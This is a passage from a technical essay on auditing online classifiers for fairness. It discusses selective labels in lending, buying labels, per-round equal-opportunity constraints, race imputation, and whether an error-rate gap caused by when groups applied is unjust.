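Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, use a sequence of coin tosses in which the coin can change to distinguish the bias of the current coin from the average of all tosses so far. A monitor can track the running average exactly by storing one number and updating it after each toss. But no monitor can predict where the average will end up without assuming something about how the coins change. In their counterexample, the coin always lands tails for $k$ rounds and heads ever after, for an unknown $k$. B's labels in the two-phase stream have this form, so an auditor at the halfway point couldn't forecast the final gap either.

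### When only accepted people reveal their labels

So far we have assumed that the auditor has every label. But a lender learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and a college learns how well a student does only if it admits them. A false negative is a rejected person who would have done well, so nobody can identify one from this kind of feedback.

The lender can't compute the FPR either. It can count the bad loans it made, but the FPR divides that count by the number of all applicants who would have defaulted, including those it rejected. The lender can still observe the share of its loans that go bad.

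An audit of accepted people alone always measures a gap of zero between the two groups' FNRs, whatever the true gap is, as Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*. This happens because every qualified person in the sample was accepted, so the measured FNR is zero in both groups. In their simulation of lending, four algorithms that relied on such data left true gaps of 30 to 41 percentage points, even though three of them were supposed to limit the gap.

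A lender could fill in the missing labels with predictions. If $\mu$ is the true share of a group's qualified people whom the lender accepts, Valdrighi and colleagues show that the share it appears to accept is

$$\mu\left(1-\frac{r\,\epsilon}{\tilde\phi}\right),$$

where $r$ is the group's rejection rate, $\epsilon$ is how far the predictions overstate the share of rejected people who are qualified, and $\tilde\phi$ is the share of the whole group that ends up with a positive label, real or predicted. Say 500 of a group's 1,000 applicants are qualified and the lender accepts 300 of those and nobody else. The true FNR is 40%. If the predictions pick out only 100 of the 200 qualified people among the rejected, the lender appears to have accepted 300 of 400, and the FNR looks like 25%. If the predictions are right about another group that also has an FNR of 40%, the lender will see a 15-point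 gap that doesn't exist.

Their own algorithm estimates these prediction errors from accepted people who resemble the rejected ones, and it accepts some riskier applicants to improve the estimates. In the lending simulation, this cut the true gap to 3 points, although the lender earned less. The algorithm needs every kind of applicant to have some chance of acceptance. It also assumes that the relation between people's features and their labels stays fixed, which does not hold for B in the two-phase stream. A model trained on B's applicants from the first half would classify all the later ones as unqualified, so the estimate would miss B's false negatives.

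### Paying for labels

Blum and Lykouris handle one-sided feedback without assuming a fixed distribution. Before each decision, their learner may choose to see the applicant's label, which adds 1 to its loss, the same as erring with certainty. For a lender, seeing the label means making the loan regardless of what the experts advise.

One version divides a run of $T$ applicants into blocks of $T^{1/3}$ and buys the label of one random person in each block. With a million applicants, that is one label in every hundred. The sleeping-experts algorithm learns only from those people. A group of size $T(g)$ then has a regret of order

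$$T^{1/6}\sqrt{T(g)\log N},$$

where $N$ is the number of copies of experts. Ignoring constants, with six copies and a group of 500,000 in a run of a million, this is about 9,500 errors, ten times the figure for a learner that sees every label. A second version samples separately within every combination of groups. Its bound depends on $T(g)^{2/3}$ and not on the length of the whole run, but ten overlapping groups multiply it by about ten. A third avoids both problems and pays with a worse exponent, $T(g)^{3/4}$.

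Some of this loss is unavoidable. If the learner collects $T^a$ labels, its regret on those people is about $T^{a/2}$. Each of them represents $T^{1-a}$ applicants, so the regret over the whole run is about $T^{1-a/2}$, and collecting the labels adds another $T^a$. The two terms balance at $a=2/3$, for a total of order $T^{2/3}$.

These guarantees cover each group's total errors, not its false negatives separately. But an auditor could use the bought labels to measure false negatives, because the choice of whom to sample doesn't depend on how qualified people look. For each sampled person, the firm would have to record what it would otherwise have decided. On a two-phase stream with a million applicants, the sample would include about 2,500 qualified people from each group, enough to estimate the FNR gap to within about 2.5 points either way. With 16,000 applicants, it would include about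 160 from each, and the margin would be about 10 points, which is still easily small enough to detect a gap of 37.5 points.

### Near-equal rates in every round

In *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback*, Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020) also let the learner see labels only for people it accepts, but they require its false positive rates to be nearly equal across groups in every round, measured on the population rather than the people who applied. The same results hold for false negative rates. They assume that applicants come from one fixed, unknown distribution.

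The learner must be fair from the first round, before it has any data. It therefore starts by accepting everyone, as $h_p$ does, for on the order of $\sqrt T$ rounds, up to a logarithmic factor. This is perfectly fair by this standard, and it reveals every label, so the learner can estimate both error rates for any rule it might use later. It then discards mixtures of rules whose estimated gap is too large and learns among the rest.

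Over $T$ applicants, the regret is of order $\sqrt T$, and the permitted gap exceeds the benchmark's by order $T^{-1/4}$. For a million applicants, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is 1,000 errors and the extra gap is about 3 percentage points. Bechavod and colleagues prove that this trade-off is the best possible. Two populations can be so similar that no learner can distinguish them for about $1/\gamma^2$ rounds, even though a rule that is fair in one has a gap above $\gamma$ in the other. Until the learner can distinguish them, it has to rely heavily on accepting everyone or rejecting everyone.

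In the opening phase of the two-phase stream, the learner would see no qualified people from B, so it would have no estimate of B's FNR. A learner that mixes $h_n$ and $h_u$ would still satisfy the every-round standard, because any such mixture has the same FNR for both groups. The standard rules out a temporary bias that would later cancel out, but it allows the full gap of 37.5 points to build up.

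### Guessing the missing groups

Lenders often don't know applicants' race, partly because of legal limits on asking, so an auditor may have to infer it from surnames and addresses. The obvious method is to assign each person to their most likely group. *ℓBISG* (2026) shows that the resulting group rates can stay wrong no matter how large the sample is.

Suppose the guesses are right for 80% of the qualified people in A and in B, and that mistakes are unrelated to when people applied. At the end of the two-phase stream, the FNR would be 55% for people labelled A and 32.5% for those labelled B. The measured gap would be 22.5 points, while the true gap is 37.5. If surnames were related to the time of application, the error in the measured gap could be larger or smaller.

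*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) compares several ways of using the estimated probabilities, including regression and maximum likelihood. They all give the same result when race is known, as with self-reported race in mortgage lending, so the choice of method matters only when race is unknown.

Other work combines a small labelled sample with a larger unlabelled one. This can save money, but the accuracy of the estimates depends on the method. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) reports simulations in which one method gave substantially biased estimates in two of four scenarios, and its confidence intervals missed the true value too often.

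Even a correct figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, hid group labels from the methods that an audit was choosing among, and the recommended method changed in 37% of cases. Rerunning the audit with complete labels and a new random seed, which also changed the sample, altered the recommendation in 54% of cases, so the 37% is less serious than it would seem alone. For a gap caused by timing, a natural comparison is to rerun the learner on the same people in random order. On the two-phase stream, the learner would soon settle on $h_u$, and both FNRs would be about 25%. The auditor could then attribute the whole gap to the order.

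### Equal treatment or an unequal burden?

If the audit finds the gap and traces it to timing, the firm has a decent defence. On any given day, qualified people from A and B had the same chance. The totals differ because more of A's qualified people applied while the firm was rejecting everyone. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) describes a similar argument about risk scores. If everyone faces the same threshold, people with the same score get the same result, and separate thresholds for each group would break that rule.

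A's members can reply that each group had 4,000 qualified people, and the firm turned away 2,500 of theirs and 1,000 of B's. They can also dispute that timing alone explains the difference. Even in the first half, $h_u$ would have made half as many errors as $h_n$ on A's applicants. The learner followed $h_n$ because nobody from B was qualified then, and all the resulting false negatives were in A.

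The second argument seems right about the cause. It doesn't show that the firm did anything wrong, since a learner that ignores groups cannot be cautious with B alone. But it means that "they applied at a bad time" is an incomplete explanation, because A's members bore some of the harm from a policy that suited B's applicants better than A's.

Causal language makes the disagreement clearer. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) treats the choice of department at Berkeley as a mediator, a step on the path from gender to admission, and asks whether a disparity that passes through it is justified. Here the path runs from group to time of application to decision, and arithmetic can't settle whether the middle step justifies the disparity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* likewise separates the mathematics of the paradox from its role in causal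 inference.

Timing can reflect how society treats a group. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) finds that how soon people reoffend differs by race, even among people with identical risk scores. It suggests unequal access to housing, work and social support as one possible explanation.

Two different histories could produce the two-phase stream. In each, B's applicants become qualified halfway through because they have taken a training course.

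In the first history, the course was always open to A but excluded B until recently. The exclusion kept B's people out of the job for the whole first half, but the FNR doesn't include this harm, because people who never got the training count as unqualified. By that measure, B is the favoured group. Equalizing the groups' overall FNRs would be perverse. Even if the firm accepted every qualified person from A after the change, A's FNR would still be 50%, because the firm had already rejected 2,000 of A's 4,000 qualified people. To match that rate, the firm would have to reject half of B's qualified people, who had only just gained access to the training.

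In the second history, the course admits only B, and its first graduates appear halfway through. A's qualified people learned the job some other way. Here A, the group the course excluded, also has the higher FNR. The firm's defence sounds much weaker, because the exclusion caused the timing that the firm appeals to.

The firm's records and every error rate are identical in both cases. An audit can show that a gap exists and that timing produced it, but someone still has to find out why the groups' qualified people applied when they did. Wu and colleagues similarly note that whether different thresholds are acceptable may depend on whether the data carry a historical bias against a group.

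### At every moment, over a window or over the whole run?

The two sides are in effect applying different standards. Blum and colleagues judge the run as a whole. The standards give these verdicts on the two-phase stream:

| FNRs must be equal... | Verdict on the idealized learner |
|---|---|
| at every moment, given the learner's current probabilities | Satisfied |
| within each half | No violation; the first half allows no comparison |
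| within a window that includes the change | Violated |
| over the whole run | Violated, by 37.5 points |

None of these is simply a stricter version of the others. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) describes a programme with 80,000 doses of vaccine for two countries. It can send 20,000 a month to the first country for two months and then do the same for the second, or it can send each country 10,000 a month for four months. Both plans give each country the same total, but the first plan leaves the second country without vaccine for two months. That plan passes an audit of the whole four months but fails an audit of any single month, whereas the two-phase stream passes in each half and fails overall. Alamdari and colleagues conclude that fairness often needs checking along the way as well as at the end.

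Checking after every decision is unreliable at first because early rates are mostly noise. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) notes that after four candidates an acceptance rate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so it applies its running requirement only after a burn-in period. A violation of that requirement is permanent, while a requirement on the long-run limit can still be met later. If the second phase went on forever, the two-phase stream would violate the running requirement but meet the long-run one.

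Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose a compromise in which older outcomes count for less. They argue that people judge fairness this way, and that counting every past outcome in full can overcompensate. In their example, Alice receives everything for ten rounds because nobody else is there. Then Bob arrives, and a rule that counts all past rounds equally gives him nearly everything until he has caught up. On the two-phase stream, if each outcome loses 0.1% of its weight per round, the idealized learner's gap is about 28 points at 1,000 rounds after the change and practically zero by the end of the run.

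Forgetting is easier to defend for Alice than for group A. Alice is one person, so what she gets later can make up for what she missed earlier. But the 2,000 qualified people from A whom the firm rejected in the first half are not the people who apply in the second, so a later improvement in A's rate doesn't help them. To put things right for them, the firm would have to invite them to apply again.
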